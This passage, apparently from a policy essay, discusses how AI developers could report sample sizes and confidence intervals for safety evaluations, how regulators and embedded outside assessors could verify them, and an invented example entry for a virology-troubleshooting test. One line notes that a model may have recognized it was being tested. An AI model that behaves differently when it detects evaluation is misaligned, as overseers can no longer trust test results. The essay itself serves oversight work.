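Only a regulator can compel a developer to report anything. Existing laws give regulators some basis for requesting sample sizes and confidence intervals, but don't explicitly require them. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, matched to the terms in the EU Code. They put these statistics, for the developer's internal tests, at the middle level, which they equate with the "state of the art". At the lowest level, "best practice", an evaluator might get only a yes-or-no assurance about those tests. Leaving the statistics out of the lowest level seems too cautious, since they take little effort to provide and are rarely sensitive.

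A regulator can easily see from a report that a count is missing, but not whether an interval is correct or whether the developer left out a test. To check those, it would need to inspect the underlying results or have someone it trusted do so. *Audit Cards* acknowledges that the accuracy of disclosures is hard to verify, and notes that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

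Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS label claims that nobody could check, ask for revisions when authors haven't justified their choice of tier, and reject papers that request confidential review in bad faith. They estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper and would start with at most five papers a year. They argue that AI companies would cooperate because the companies want the prestige of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but a company can release a model without submitting anything to a conference, and a 200-page model report would take a panel much longer to check.

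Outside assessors who work inside the companies are the newest option. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there are six METR assessors and that Anthropic can't veto their published conclusions.

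OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce has the role closest to that of a journal's statistical reviewer. Its staff have six weeks to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

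Such assessors could compare a published sample size with the test logs, recalculate an interval, or report that a developer had run five tests and published one, all without revealing any test questions. But they cannot delay a release, and they work under agreements with the companies they assess. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot seems much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of that promise.

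Companies can also limit what assessors publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, though METR was free to say so. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. That right would be valuable under a mandate, because an assessor could at least report that a company had withheld the sample size for a particular test.

The most workable arrangement is probably for a regulator to set the reporting duties and penalties, and for assessors with access to the raw results to check the numbers and send them to both the regulator and the company. Conferences would still be useful for improving the methods.

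### A model entry

An entry has to be short to be useful. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* said policymakers have little time and tend to read evaluation reports at a high level. The invented entry below meets the first three duties and includes a threshold fixed in advance. "Pass" means the whole 95% interval lies below the threshold. Nothing in the entry would help an attacker or a competitor.

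| Part of the entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's true score is below 50% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. |
| Sample | 400 private multiple-choice questions, five on each of 80 scenarios. Three runs per question. Fixed answer key, no graders. |
| Result | 38% correct. 95% interval: 32% to 44%. 99% interval: 31% to 45%. |
| What the interval covers | Generalized accuracy on new scenarios of the same kind. Standard error of 2.9 points, clustered by scenario. |
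| Threshold | 50%, filed with an outside assessor on March 2, before we first tested this model. |
| Reason for the sample size | We expected a standard error of 3 points. A model with a true score of exactly 50% would then pass about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true score of 40% about 90% of the time. |
| Changes to the plan | We doubled the token limit because scores were still rising. The score at the original limit was 35%. |
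| What the interval leaves out | Better prompting might raise the score, and the model may have recognized the test. Multiple-choice answers may not reflect how much the model would help in a laboratory. |
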